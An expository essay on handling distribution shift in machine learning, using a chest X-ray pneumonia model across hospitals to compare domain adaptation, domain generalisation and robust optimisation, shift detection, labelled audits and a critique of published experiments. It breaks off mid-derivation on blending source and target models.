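# Choosing between domain adaptation, domain generalisation and a single robust model

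## The three strategies and what it means to know the deployment data

A predictive machine-learning model learns from examples paired with the right answers. The standard theory assumes that the data it is later used on follow the same probability distribution as those examples. Often they do not, and the model then makes more mistakes in use than it did in testing. Researchers have three broad ways of dealing with this. Domain adaptation fits the model to one particular setting where it will be used. Domain generalisation trains it on several settings, in the hope that what it learns carries over to settings nobody has data from. The third strategy is to train a single robust model that keeps its error low over a range of conditions, and to use it unchanged everywhere.

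Suppose a model flags pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its builders have X-rays and confirmed diagnoses from three hospitals, and a fourth hospital wants to use the model. The fourth has different scanners, older patients, and perhaps a larger share of sick people among those it X-rays. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a pneumonia detector may rely on background marks that come from the imaging device and are unrelated to the lungs. If the fourth hospital's device leaves no such marks, that detector can no longer use the main feature it relied on.

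How the builders can deal with it depends on what they know about the fourth hospital. They may have some of its X-rays with diagnoses, some without, or just a few facts from a phone call. There may also be no fourth hospital yet, only a plan to sell the model.

### Domains, risk and shift

Write $x$ for an input (an X-ray) and $y$ for its label (pneumonia or not). A domain is a joint distribution $P(x, y)$, which gives the probability of every pairing of image and diagnosis in one setting. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) uses this definition, as does most later work. A source domain supplies labelled training data. The target domain, or target, is where the model will be used, and the deployment data (also called serving data) are the inputs it receives there.

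The risk of a model $f$ on a domain $P$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate. Builders can't calculate it exactly because they have only a sample from the distribution. The average loss on that sample is the empirical risk. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that empirical risk approaches true risk as the sample grows, but only for the distribution that produced the sample. A million X-rays from the first three hospitals let builders estimate the error rate precisely at those hospitals, but the estimate may not hold at others.

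A joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$, and the usual names for shifts record which factor changes:

- Covariate shift: $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays. The fourth hospital has older patients, but an X-ray of a given appearance means there what it means elsewhere.
- Label shift: $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ stays. Pneumonia is twice as common at the fourth hospital, and each case looks the way cases look elsewhere.
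- Concept shift, also called posterior drift: $P(y \mid x)$ changes. The fourth hospital's radiologists apply a looser standard, so the same image gets a different label.

These definitions overlap. Suppose a white patch appears in 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, a patient whose X-ray shows the patch has a 50% chance of having the disease. If half of the patients have pneumonia, that chance is 90%. Label shift therefore changes $P(y \mid x)$ too, so it makes sense to reserve the term concept shift for changes that class frequencies cannot explain.

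New scanners are a harder case. Surveys commonly file them under covariate shift, as *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) does. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, are more careful. They treat the image as an imperfect measurement of anatomy that nobody observes directly, and they call a change in the measuring process acquisition shift. If the fourth hospital's scanner is too coarse to show early pneumonia, a clean-looking image is weaker evidence of health there, so $P(y \mid x)$ has changed. Treating a new scanner as covariate shift therefore assumes that $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Castro and colleagues also describe manifestation shift, in which the disease itself takes a different form in the body, and they see no remedy for it without strong assumptions about how the forms differ.

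Some assumption about how the target differs from the sources is unavoidable. If they can differ without limit, the error on the target can be arbitrarily bad, so training on the sources is arguably pointless, as Castro and colleagues observe.

### What each strategy minimises

Domain adaptation has one fixed target $T$, and its aim is

$$\min_f \; R_T(f)$$

The builders may use data from $T$ or facts about it. The adaptation is supervised if they have labelled examples from $T$ and unsupervised if they have only its inputs, in which case they need an indirect way to estimate $R_T$.

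Domain generalisation replaces the fixed target with a family of possible domains and a probability distribution $Q$ over that family. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, suggest thinking of $Q$ in medical imaging as a distribution over candidate hospitals. The three source hospitals are draws from $Q$, the next customer will be another draw, and the aim is a low expected risk on that new draw:

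$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{P\sim Q}\,[R_P(f)]$$

The builders may use labelled data from the sources, and the differences between them, but no data from the target. Their real sample size is therefore the number of hospitals. Eastwood and colleagues prove a bound with two error terms for their own variant of the objective. One term shrinks as each domain contributes more examples, and the other shrinks only as the number of domains grows. Data from only three hospitals provides little information about $Q$, however many patients each has.

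For the single robust model the builders write down an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$, the set of distributions they want to guard against, and minimise the worst risk over it:

$$\min_f \; \sup_{P\in\mathcal{U}} R_P(f)$$

This is distributionally robust optimisation, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys at length. A common choice of $\mathcal{U}$ is every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data's distribution. At distance zero, the set contains only that distribution and the method reduces to ordinary training. As the distance grows, the model has to cope with hospitals less and less like those in the training data, including some that will never exist. The builders need no data from the target, but they do have to decide how wide the set should be.

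All three have the same baseline, pooled training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It puts all $n$ source examples together, ignores which hospital each one came from, and minimises the average loss:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Some versions weight every hospital equally, so that the largest does not dominate.

The objectives can disagree about which model is better. Imagine two finished models and a family of four equally likely hospitals, with these error rates:

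| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Hospital D | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 24% | 9% | 24% |
| Model 2 | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |

Model 1 has the lower expected risk, and Model 2 has the lower worst-case risk. Either can be the right choice, depending on which risk matters and which hospitals the model must serve. Model 1 is better for someone who serves only Hospital A, and Model 2 is better for someone who serves only Hospital D.

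### Where the names came from, and how far they overlap

Speech recognition researchers were using the term "domain adaptation" by the 1990s. Recognisers already started from a speaker-independent model and adjusted it to one person with a little of that person's speech. In *Domain Adaptation with Clustered Language Models*, Ueberla (1997) reasoned that a model of word sequences might be adapted from one kind of text to another in the same way, and tested this by adapting from patents to the *Wall Street Journal*. Compared with building a model from the target text alone, adaptation cut the word error rate by less than 11% in relative terms, and the gain was small once several tens of thousands of words of target text were available. In *Domain Adaptation for Statistical Classifiers*, Daumé and Marcu (2011) addressed the problem in language processing more widely and noted that it was called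 both domain adaptation and transfer. They gave the example of "monitor", which is almost always a verb in the *Wall Street Journal* and most likely a noun in technical documentation.

Domain generalisation began with a problem in analysing blood samples. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017), the full version of a 2011 conference paper, describes a laboratory that has measurements of individual cells from past patients. An expert has marked which of those cells are of the type that matters, and a new patient arrives whose cells nobody has marked. Each patient is a domain. According to *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the 2011 paper was the first to pose the problem formally, and Muandet and colleagues coined the name two years later. They objected to adaptation on practical grounds, because a laboratory would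 have to repeat it for every new patient.

The robust approach is older than the other two. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They credit the term "distributional robustness" to the statistician Peter Huber in 1981.

The three terms have separate origins, and their meanings overlap. Domain generalisation usually yields one model that stays the same everywhere, which also describes a robust model. Eastwood and colleagues point out that researchers have posed domain generalisation as both an average-case and a worst-case problem. They propose an objective in between, which minimises the risk level that the model stays under with probability $\alpha$, where $\alpha = 1$ gives the worst case. *Domain Adaptation and Generalization on Functional Medical Images* (2022) defines domain generalisation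 by the worst-case formula, and *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) lists distributionally robust optimisation among domain generalisation methods. Adaptation can also be combined with robustness. The method in *Distributionally Robust Domain Adaptation* (2022) reweights the source data to resemble the target, then guards against a set of distributions centred on the reweighted data.

Domain generalisation does not always exclude target data. In Blanchard and colleagues' original setting, the predictor receives the new patient's unlabelled cells as a batch and adjusts its answers to them, which many people would now call adaptation. It is more useful to distinguish the three strategies by where they get their information. Domain adaptation gets it from the target itself, domain generalisation from the differences between sources, and a single robust model from a set that its builders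 have stated.

### Five levels of knowledge

It is common to say that adaptation is for a known target distribution and generalisation for an unknown one. "Known" is too coarse a word for this, because a hospital can be well understood in one respect and a blank in another. Tamang and colleagues use a finer scale, with labelled target data for transfer learning, unlabelled target data for domain adaptation and none for domain generalisation. That still leaves out plain facts about the target, which are often the easiest thing to get. Five levels cover the cases a builder is likely to meet:

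| What the builders have | In the X-ray example | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled target examples | A few hundred of the fourth hospital's X-rays, with diagnoses | Supervised domain adaptation |
| Unlabelled target inputs | Its X-rays without diagnoses | Unsupervised domain adaptation |
| Descriptive facts about the target | Its pneumonia rate, its make of scanner | Adaptation by correcting for the facts or by giving them to the model as an input |
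| Several source domains only | Labelled X-rays from the first three hospitals | Domain generalisation |
| One source and nothing else | Labelled X-rays from one hospital | A single robust model |

Each row shows what that level adds. Pooled training and a single robust model are possible at every level, and so is domain generalisation if there are two or more sources.

Labelled target examples are the most informative and usually the scarcest. Daumé and Marcu describe the typical case as having plenty of labelled source data but very little labelled target data, because labelling by hand is expensive. They also note that source data are useless if they are unrelated to the target, and that no adaptation is needed if the source and target are identical.

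Unlabelled inputs are much easier to get than labelled ones, since a working hospital produces them every day. Castro and colleagues stress that data after deployment arrive without confirmed diagnoses, which makes it hard or impossible to measure how well the model performs. Some shifts also cannot be detected from inputs alone. For example, if the radiologists' standard has changed, the images look the same as before.

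Among descriptive facts about the deployment data, class frequency is the most useful to know. If an epidemiological study gives the pneumonia rate at the fourth hospital, builders can correct for label shift as Castro and colleagues propose, by weighting each training example by $P_T(y)/P_S(y)$, the frequency of its class in the target data divided by its frequency in the source data. If the rate is 10% in the source data and 20% at the fourth hospital, pneumonia cases get a weight of 2 and the rest get about 0.89. Builders can also leave the trained model unchanged and recalibrate its output probabilities, which *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) calls for whenever disease frequency changes. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) adds that such light recalibration depends on nothing else having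 shifted.

The make of scanner, the imaging protocol or the age range of the patients does not come with a formula of this kind. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, treat such facts as an extra input, so that the model computes $f(x, m)$, where $m$ describes the domain. In their language examples $m$ is the age of the person who labelled a sentence, or a batch of other reviews by the same reviewer. They compare the lowest risk attainable with no domain information, with partial information $m$, and with full knowledge of the domain:

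$$R^*_{\text{none}} \;\ge\; R^*_{\text{partial}} \;\ge\; R^*_{\text{full}}$$

The inequality means that extra knowledge never makes the best possible classifier worse, but a model that has learned from limited data can still use the extra input badly. If the three source hospitals have three makes of scanner and the fourth has a different one, the model has had no examples from which to learn what the fourth hospital's value of $m$ implies.

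When the builders have several sources and no information about the target, they can compare the sources to see what tends to vary between hospitals, although pooled training, which ignores these differences, is hard to beat. With data from only one hospital, they can't tell from the data that the device's background marks are specific to that hospital, so they have to supply the variation themselves, for instance by adding noise to the images or changing their contrast. Zhou and colleagues classify this case as single-source domain generalisation and note that it is close to research on robustness to corrupted images.

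A target's level can also drop over time. In the terms used here, a hospital that replaces its scanners becomes a new domain, and the labelled X-rays it supplied the year before become source data. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* gives the example of a patient population that changes when a new disease appears in a pandemic. Tamang and colleagues describe electricity-demand models that fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. Ueberla had already distinguished static adaptation, a one-time move from one domain to another, from dynamic adaptation, which continues while the system runs. A similar approach today is test-time adaptation, in which the model adjusts during use to the unlabelled inputs it receives. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places it between domain adaptation and domain generalisation.

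## Finding out how the deployment data differ from the training data

Before the builders choose a strategy for the fourth hospital, they can examine whatever data it has sent them. Unlabelled X-rays are enough to show whether its images look different from the training images. The builders need labels to learn whether the same image calls for a different diagnosis there, though even a hundred can be useful.

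### Telling source inputs from target inputs

A common check is to train a second model, a domain classifier, to tell source images from target images. The builders mix equal numbers of both, label each one "source" or "target", train on part of the mixture and measure accuracy on the rest. The classifier doesn't use the diagnoses. If the two sets of images follow the same distribution, no classifier can beat guessing, and accuracy will be close to 50%. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) describes a version in which the domain classifier receives the same features as the diagnostic model, and a binomial test checks whether its accuracy differs from 50% by more than chance would explain.

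The accuracy is also a rough measure of distance. The best accuracy that any domain classifier can reach is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_S(x), P_T(x))$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of images. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A real domain classifier usually falls short of the best one, so the true distance may be larger than its accuracy suggests.

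Statistical significance is a poor measure of a shift's size. A domain classifier that guesses at random will, in 95% of cases, score between about 43% and 57% on 200 held-out images and between 49% and 51% on 10,000. An accuracy of 52% would therefore be indistinguishable from guessing in the small test but clear evidence of a shift in the large one. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* cites a comparison of detection methods on models that grade eye damage from diabetes. In that comparison, the domain classifier detected the shifts tested, but its sensitivity depended on the number of test images.

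A domain classifier's high accuracy does not mean that the diagnostic model will do badly. If the fourth hospital prints its name in the corner of every X-ray, the classifier can reach 100% from the name alone, while the diagnostic model may not use that corner at all. *MAGDiff* (2023) acknowledges that some shifts have little effect on a model's accuracy, but considers them worth detecting because they can be symptoms of wrong assumptions or changed conditions.

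Low accuracy is more informative, but only if $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in training and deployment. The model's error rate on any given kind of image is then also the same, and only the mix of images differs, so the overall error rate cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the two mixes. If even the best possible domain classifier is right only 51% of the time, that distance is 0.02 and the error rate can rise by at most 2 percentage points. This limit does not hold if the builders' domain classifier scored 51% because it is a poor one, and a better one would have reached 70%.

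It helps to look at the images that produced the number. *Failing Loudly* (2018) proposes showing a person the target images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target. A radiologist might see at once that they all carry a printed name, which is probably harmless, or that the patients were lying in bed, which may not be.

*Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023), a survey of models that read tissue slides, recommends comparing source and target images by their features rather than their raw pixel values. It cites a study of such slides in which a distance between features correlated strongly with how well neural networks performed on new data, so the size of a shift can sometimes predict the loss in performance.

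A domain classifier needs retraining for every new target, which *Automatic dataset shift identification* describes as highly impractical for continuous monitoring. A simpler method is to compare the diagnostic model's outputs at the two hospitals, which also detected the tested shifts in the diabetes comparison. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) tests more directly for harmful shifts. Its method, the Detectron, trains an ensemble of classifiers to agree with one another on the source data and disagree on the target data. If they disagree much more on target images than on fresh source images, the source data don't determine the right answers for those target images. The paper reports that the method outperformed earlier detectors, particularly with as few as ten target examples.

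### What unlabelled inputs leave open

All these methods detect only changes in $P(x)$. If the fourth hospital receives the same kinds of X-ray as the others but applies a looser standard for pneumonia, the domain classifier will score about 50%, even with a million more images.

Covariate shift means that $P(x)$ has changed and $P(y \mid x)$ has not. Unlabelled images can confirm only the change in $P(x)$, so *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* claims too much when it concludes that covariate shift is the only kind of shift anyone can identify without labels.

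Take the white patch again, which appears in 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. At the source hospitals one patient in ten has pneumonia, so 18% of all X-rays show the patch. At the fourth hospital 50% do. A domain classifier that sees only the patch would be right 66% of the time, so there is clearly a shift. Two explanations fit equally well:

| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
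|---|---|---|
| What changed | More patients have pneumonia | Images with a patch are more common for some other reason |
| Share of X-rays with a patch | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of pneumonia, given a patch | 90% | 50% |
| Share of patients with pneumonia | 50% | about 26% |

The unlabelled data are identical in both columns, but the correct probabilities are far apart. With real images, which have many features, the builders can sometimes rule out label shift, because no change in class frequencies would produce the images they see. They cannot rule out covariate shift in this way, since it allows any change in $P(x)$. In this example, the builders could use the hospital's pneumonia rate to tell the two explanations apart, so asking the hospital for it could be more useful than collecting thousands of extra images.

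### A small labelled audit

To measure the model's error at the fourth hospital, the builders have to label some of its X-rays. They draw images at random from those the model will receive, obtain diagnoses for them, and count how often the model is right. If it is right on a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ images, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If a model's accuracy is 80%, estimating it from 100 labelled examples gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples, so 400 give about 4 points and 1,600 give about 2.

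Whether 100 labels are enough depends on how much accuracy has dropped. If the model was right 92% of the time at the source hospitals and scores 80% in the audit, its true accuracy at the fourth hospital is probably between 72% and 88%, and the drop is real. If it was right 85% of the time at the source hospitals, the same audit result could occur with no drop.

The margin of error is wider for rare classes. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, 100 random X-rays contain about ten cases. If the model catches eight of them, the margin of error on that 80% is roughly 25 points. Builders who care mainly about missed cases therefore need a larger audit, or one that deliberately includes more images likely to show pneumonia and corrects for this afterwards. Apart from this deliberate oversampling, the X-rays have to be chosen at random. If the hospital's doctors send only the ones that puzzled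 them, the audit will make the model look worse than it is.

An audit like this measures the total error, whatever its cause. To find concept shift, the builders have to compare labels on the same or similar images. If they suspect the diagnostic standard differs, they can ask radiologists from a source hospital to read the same 100 X-rays without seeing the fourth hospital's diagnoses. Suppose the two groups disagree on 15 images, and the fourth hospital's radiologists diagnosed pneumonia on 13 of them. If the standards were the same, the disagreements should split about evenly, so 13 out of 15 is good evidence that the fourth hospital's standard is looser.

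The builders can also check the model's probabilities against the audit. If the probabilities average 20% over the 100 audited images, about 20 patients should have pneumonia, give or take 8. If 38 do, the model's version of $P(y \mid x)$ is wrong for this hospital. The cause could be a different standard or label shift, which also changes $P(y \mid x)$. The model's probabilities may also never have been reliable, so the builders should first run the same check on held-out source data.

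All of this depends on accurate labels. According to *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology*, changes in $P(y \mid x)$ are harder to detect than other shifts because detecting them requires such labels. If the fourth hospital's diagnoses are careless, the audit will partly measure diagnostic errors.

### Splitting a drop in performance

If the audit shows a real drop, the builders will want to know how much of it comes from different images and how much from a different relation between image and diagnosis, because the remedies differ. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky propose a way to split the drop in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023).

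Their method requires labels from both domains. Write $e_S(x)$ for the model's error rate on images like $x$ at the source hospitals, and $e_T(x)$ for its error rate on such images at the fourth. The method defines a shared distribution $C$ over images that occur in both places and splits the drop into three terms:

$$R_T - R_S = \big(\mathbb{E}_{C}[e_S] - \mathbb{E}_{P_S}[e_S]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{C}[e_T - e_S] + \big(\mathbb{E}_{P_T}[e_T] - \mathbb{E}_{C}[e_T]\big)$$

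In the first term, only the mix of images changes, from the source mix to the shared one. In the second, only the relation between images and diagnoses changes. In the third, only the mix of images changes, from the shared mix to the target one.

Here is a made-up case with two kinds of X-ray:

| | Share at sources | Share at fourth hospital | Error at sources | Error at fourth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
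| Clear images | 80% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Faint images | 20% | 80% | 20% | 30% |

The overall error rises 17 points, from 8% to 25%. Suppose the shared distribution is half clear and half faint. Moving from the source mix to the shared mix raises the error from 8% to 12.5%, or 4.5 points. Switching to the fourth hospital's diagnoses adds 5 points, and moving to that hospital's own mix adds the remaining 7.5. The change in the mix of images therefore accounts for 12 points, and the change in the relation between image and diagnosis accounts for 5.

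The split depends on the choice of $C$. The change in the relation would account for only 2 points if the builders used the source mix, but 8 if they used the target mix. No choice is neutral, because the relation changed only for faint images and the hospitals have different numbers of those. Using images that occur in both places at least avoids guessing how the source hospitals would have diagnosed images they never see.

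If most of the drop comes from the images, the builders can look for more training data with faint images, or use methods that need only unlabelled target inputs. If most of it comes from the relation, more source data of the same kind will not help much. Cai and colleagues add that when adaptation methods cannot repair the drop, the existing training data may not be useful for the target, and the builders may need to collect and label more data.

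Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong studied how often each kind of shift occurs in tabular data (rows and columns, such as census records). *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) summarises their finding that covariate shift dominates in image data, while concept shift is prevalent in tables. The researchers also propose an algorithm that finds the risky regions of the input space, so that builders know where better data would help most. A later paper, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), examines 7,650 shifts from one place to another in three tabular datasets. It gives the same account of how images and tables differ. People label images consistently, while tables often lack variables that affect the outcome.

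A missing variable can produce concept shift even if nothing about the underlying process has changed. Let $u$ be a variable that the table leaves out. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_u P(y \mid x, u)\,P(u \mid x)$$

Suppose a model predicts income ($y$) from age, education and occupation ($x$), but the data don't record whether a person lives in a city ($u$). Even if $P(y \mid x, u)$ is the same everywhere, $P(y \mid x)$ will differ between a region where most people live in cities and one where few do. If the builders can add $u$ to the data, this concept shift becomes a covariate shift, which is easier to handle. Collecting a new variable may therefore be better than collecting more rows.

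The builders should not assume that $P(y \mid x)$ is stable just because their inputs are images. Radiologists disagree about whether an X-ray shows early pneumonia more often than people disagree about whether a photograph shows a dog, so the same X-ray may be labelled differently in the training and deployment data.

### What knowing the target can be worth

Diagnosing the difference takes time and labels, so it helps to know how much the builders could gain from knowing their target domain. As described in the previous section, Zhu and colleagues show that the risk of the best possible classifier never rises as knowledge of the domain goes from none to partial to full.

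The reason is that a classifier can always ignore extra information. The step from partial to full knowledge also assumes that the partial information $m$ adds no information about inputs and labels once the domain is known. A hospital's make of scanner satisfies this assumption, since anyone who fully knows the hospital already knows its scanner.

The size of the gain depends on the case. For example, an X-ray might be equally likely to come from Hospital A or Hospital B. A patient with an image like this one has pneumonia with probability 0.9 at Hospital A and 0.2 at Hospital B.

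With no information about the hospital, the chance of pneumonia is the average, 0.55, so the best answer is "pneumonia", which is wrong with probability 0.45.

With full knowledge, the best answer is "pneumonia" at A, which is wrong with probability 0.1, and "healthy" at B, which is wrong with probability 0.2. The average error is 0.15.

Suppose the model has an indicator that identifies the right hospital 80% of the time. If it indicates A, the chance of pneumonia is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$, so the model predicts "pneumonia" and is wrong with probability 0.24. If it indicates B, the chance of pneumonia is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.34$, so the model predicts "healthy" and is wrong with probability 0.34. The average error is 0.29.

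A weak indicator does not reduce the error here. If the indicator is right with probability $q$ and points to B, the chance of pneumonia is $0.9 - 0.7q$, which falls below one half only if $q$ is above about 0.57. With a less reliable indicator, the best answer is "pneumonia" whichever way it points, and the error stays at 0.45. Above 0.57, the error is $0.85 - 0.7q$, so each extra percentage point of reliability reduces the error by 0.7 percentage points.

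Zhu and colleagues prove the general version. Let $f_{\text{none}}$ and $f_{\text{partial}}$ be the best classifiers without and with the information $m$. Let the margin $\gamma(x,m)$ be the probability of the most likely class minus that of the second most likely, given $x$ and $m$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{none}} \ne f_{\text{partial}}\}\big] \;\le\; R^*_{\text{none}} - R^*_{\text{partial}} \;\le\; P\big(f_{\text{none}} \ne f_{\text{partial}}\big)$$

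Information about the domain helps only if it changes the answer, and it helps most when the new answer is confident. In the example, the answer changes when the indicator points to B, which happens half the time, and the margin is then $0.66 - 0.34 = 0.32$. The lower bound is therefore $0.5 \times 0.32 = 0.16$, which equals the gain from 0.45 to 0.29. With only two classes, the lower bound is always exact.

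A similar bound covers the gap between partial and full knowledge. Also, if the margin is at least $\gamma$ everywhere, and two independent draws of $m$ for the same input lead to different answers with probability at least $\epsilon$, the gain is at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$. In the example, this guarantees a gain of at least 0.08, half of the actual gain.

The information $m$ can also be a batch of unlabelled inputs from the target. These inputs alone cannot reveal concept shift, because they don't show how the target labels them. But if the builders have many source domains, they can learn how the appearance of a domain's inputs relates to its labels. For example, hospitals with many faint images might also tend to use a looser labelling standard. The fourth hospital's images would then give a clue about its standard, if the pattern holds there too. Three source hospitals are too few to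 learn such a pattern reliably.

### When one classifier is best everywhere

In the opposite case, the best answer for each input is the same in all domains. Zhu and colleagues call a classifier that always gives this answer a universal Bayes classifier, where "Bayes" means that it has the lowest possible error. Knowing the domain then doesn't help, so $R^*_{\text{none}} = R^*_{\text{partial}} = R^*_{\text{full}}$. They give this as the reason pooled training is so hard to beat on the usual image benchmarks.

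The condition is about the best answer, so the probabilities can differ. Suppose Hospital B's probability in the example were 0.6 instead of 0.2. There would still be a concept shift, but "pneumonia" would be the best answer at both hospitals, and the error would be 0.25 whether or not the hospital was known. Knowing the hospital can still matter if doctors use the model's probabilities, or if a missed case is worse than a false alarm.

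The condition also holds if inputs from different domains never overlap. For example, a sketch of a dog looks so different from a photograph of one that a sufficiently flexible model can identify the domain from the image alone.

A less flexible model may still benefit from receiving the domain as an input. In a small example from Zhu and colleagues, inputs in one domain lie between 0 and 2, and the correct label changes at 1. In the other, they lie between 4 and 6, and the label changes at 5. A single rule covering both ranges can classify every input correctly, but a linear classifier has only one threshold. If the threshold is at 1 or 5, the classifier gets half of the other domain wrong. If it also receives the domain as an input, it can use a different threshold for each domain and make no mistakes. The researchers prove that this advantage vanishes in the limit as models become flexible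 enough to represent any classifier.

Builders with training data from several hospitals can estimate whether information about the target hospital would help before they collect it. They train one model with the hospital's name as an input and another without it, then compare the two on new patients from the training hospitals. If the name makes no difference with a flexible model and plenty of data, information about the target hospital will probably not help much either, unless that hospital is unlike the others.

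### Three experiments on domain information

Zhu and colleagues tested their theory by comparing pooled training with the same training plus a description of the domain:

| Task | Domain | Description given to the model | Pooled training | With description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | The person who labelled it | Personal profile | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| Star rating of an Amazon review | The reviewer | 20 other reviews by the same person | 72.2% | 73.4% |
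| Object in an image, smallest CLIP model | Visual style | A phrase such as "a pencil sketch" | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Object in an image, largest CLIP model | Visual style | The same | 98.6% | 98.6% |

People rated sentences on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, and often disagreed about the same sentence. Each rater's profile listed age, race, income, education, politics and several other facts. The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on 59,235 ratings by 1,481 people and tested it on 1,419 ratings by 878 people. Three methods that use domain labels only during training scored between 48.1% and 49.1%, no better than pooled training.

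A jump of 41 points raises the question of whether the people in the test were new to the model. The paper and its appendix do not say, but two other papers make it fairly clear that they were not. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) counts 60,654 ratings by 1,481 people in the whole dataset. Zhu and colleagues' training and test ratings also total 60,654, and their training set includes all 1,481 people, so everyone in the test must be in it too. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the dataset's original split, whose training and test sets are the same sizes as Zhu and colleagues', and states that both sets contain the same people.

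The profiles therefore recur as well, and a detailed profile can identify a rater. To test this, Orlikowski and colleagues trained the language model Llama 3 8B on five rating tasks, including this one, and gave it each rater's age, gender, race and education. For raters who had also appeared in training, profiles improved the predictions, but an identification number improved them much more, and adding the profile to the number brought no substantial gain. The improvement from profiles came mainly from raters whose combination of facts was unique in the test set. For new raters, the gains from profiles were negligible. Zhu and colleagues' profiles have twelve fields instead of four, so they identify individuals even more precisely.

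Deng and colleagues found a similar contrast with BERT on the same sentiment data. They gave the model learned representations of each person and of the labels that person had chosen before. Accuracy rose from 47.1% to 64.6% for familiar people but fell from 43.9% to 37.9% for new people.

Recurrence does not fully account for the 90.5%, however. By Zhu and colleagues' own ordering, a profile can never be more useful than the person's identity. Yet their model with profiles did far better than Deng and colleagues' model, which was given the person's identity. The difference must come from how the models learned or from some detail of the data. Zhu and colleagues trained for ten passes over the data and Deng and colleagues for three, at a fifth of the learning rate, which may explain part of it. Neither paper tests this. Until someone repeats the experiment with new people, the 90.5% is evidence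 about recognising familiar raters and very little evidence about domain generalisation.

The Amazon experiment is a fairer test, because all 1,334 reviewers in the test set were new. The model received 20 other reviews by the same person, without their star ratings, and could use the writing style as a clue to how generously that person rates. Average accuracy rose by 1.2 points. Accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile, for whom the model is less accurate than for about 90% of reviewers, rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. The average gain is about as large as the variation between training runs, which was 1.1 points for pooled training. However, adding the other reviews also raised average accuracy in further tests with frozen language models, by between 0.2 and 1.1 points. So unlabelled text from a new reviewer seems to help slightly.

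The image experiment uses PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. The researchers trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. They expected the description to add little, because the kind of object doesn't depend on the style, and for the largest models the gain was mostly small. Among the DINOv2 image models, the description added 1.4 points for the smallest and 0.3 for the largest. Among the newer DINOv3 models, it added 1.6 points for the smallest, 2.7 for the middle one and 0.8 for the largest, so the gain did not fall steadily with size.

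These gains cannot come from a better understanding of sketches. The researchers trained only a linear classifier on frozen image features, so the phrase "a pencil sketch" shifts each class's score by an amount that is the same for every sketch. At most, it makes the model slightly more likely to predict "horse" and slightly less likely to predict "dog" for all sketches.

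## When labelled examples from the target are available

Suppose the fourth hospital supplies a few hundred X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. The builders can keep the model they trained on the first three hospitals, train a new one on the fourth hospital's images alone, or use both sets of data, which is called supervised domain adaptation. Whether adaptation beats the other two depends mostly on how many labels there are and how inaccurate the original model is on the fourth hospital's images.

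### Source model, target model or a blend

The trade-off is easiest to calculate in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from, say, 20 features. A model's excess error is its mean squared error on the target minus that of the best linear model for the target. Suppose the source model was trained on so much data that its excess error of 0.05 comes entirely from the mismatch between source and target, so more source data would not reduce it.

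A model trained only on $n$ target examples has no mismatch, but it fits some of the noise in those examples. If the noise has variance 1, the expected excess error is about $20/n$. At $n = 400$, both models have an expected excess error of about 0.05.

The builders can also average the two models' coefficients, with weight $\omega$ on the target model and $1-\omega$ on the source model. The target model's errors are random and average out to zero, while the source model's error is fixed, so on average the two do not reinforce each other. The blend's expected excess error is

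$$\omega^2\,\frac{20}{n} + (1-\omega)^2 \times 0.05$$

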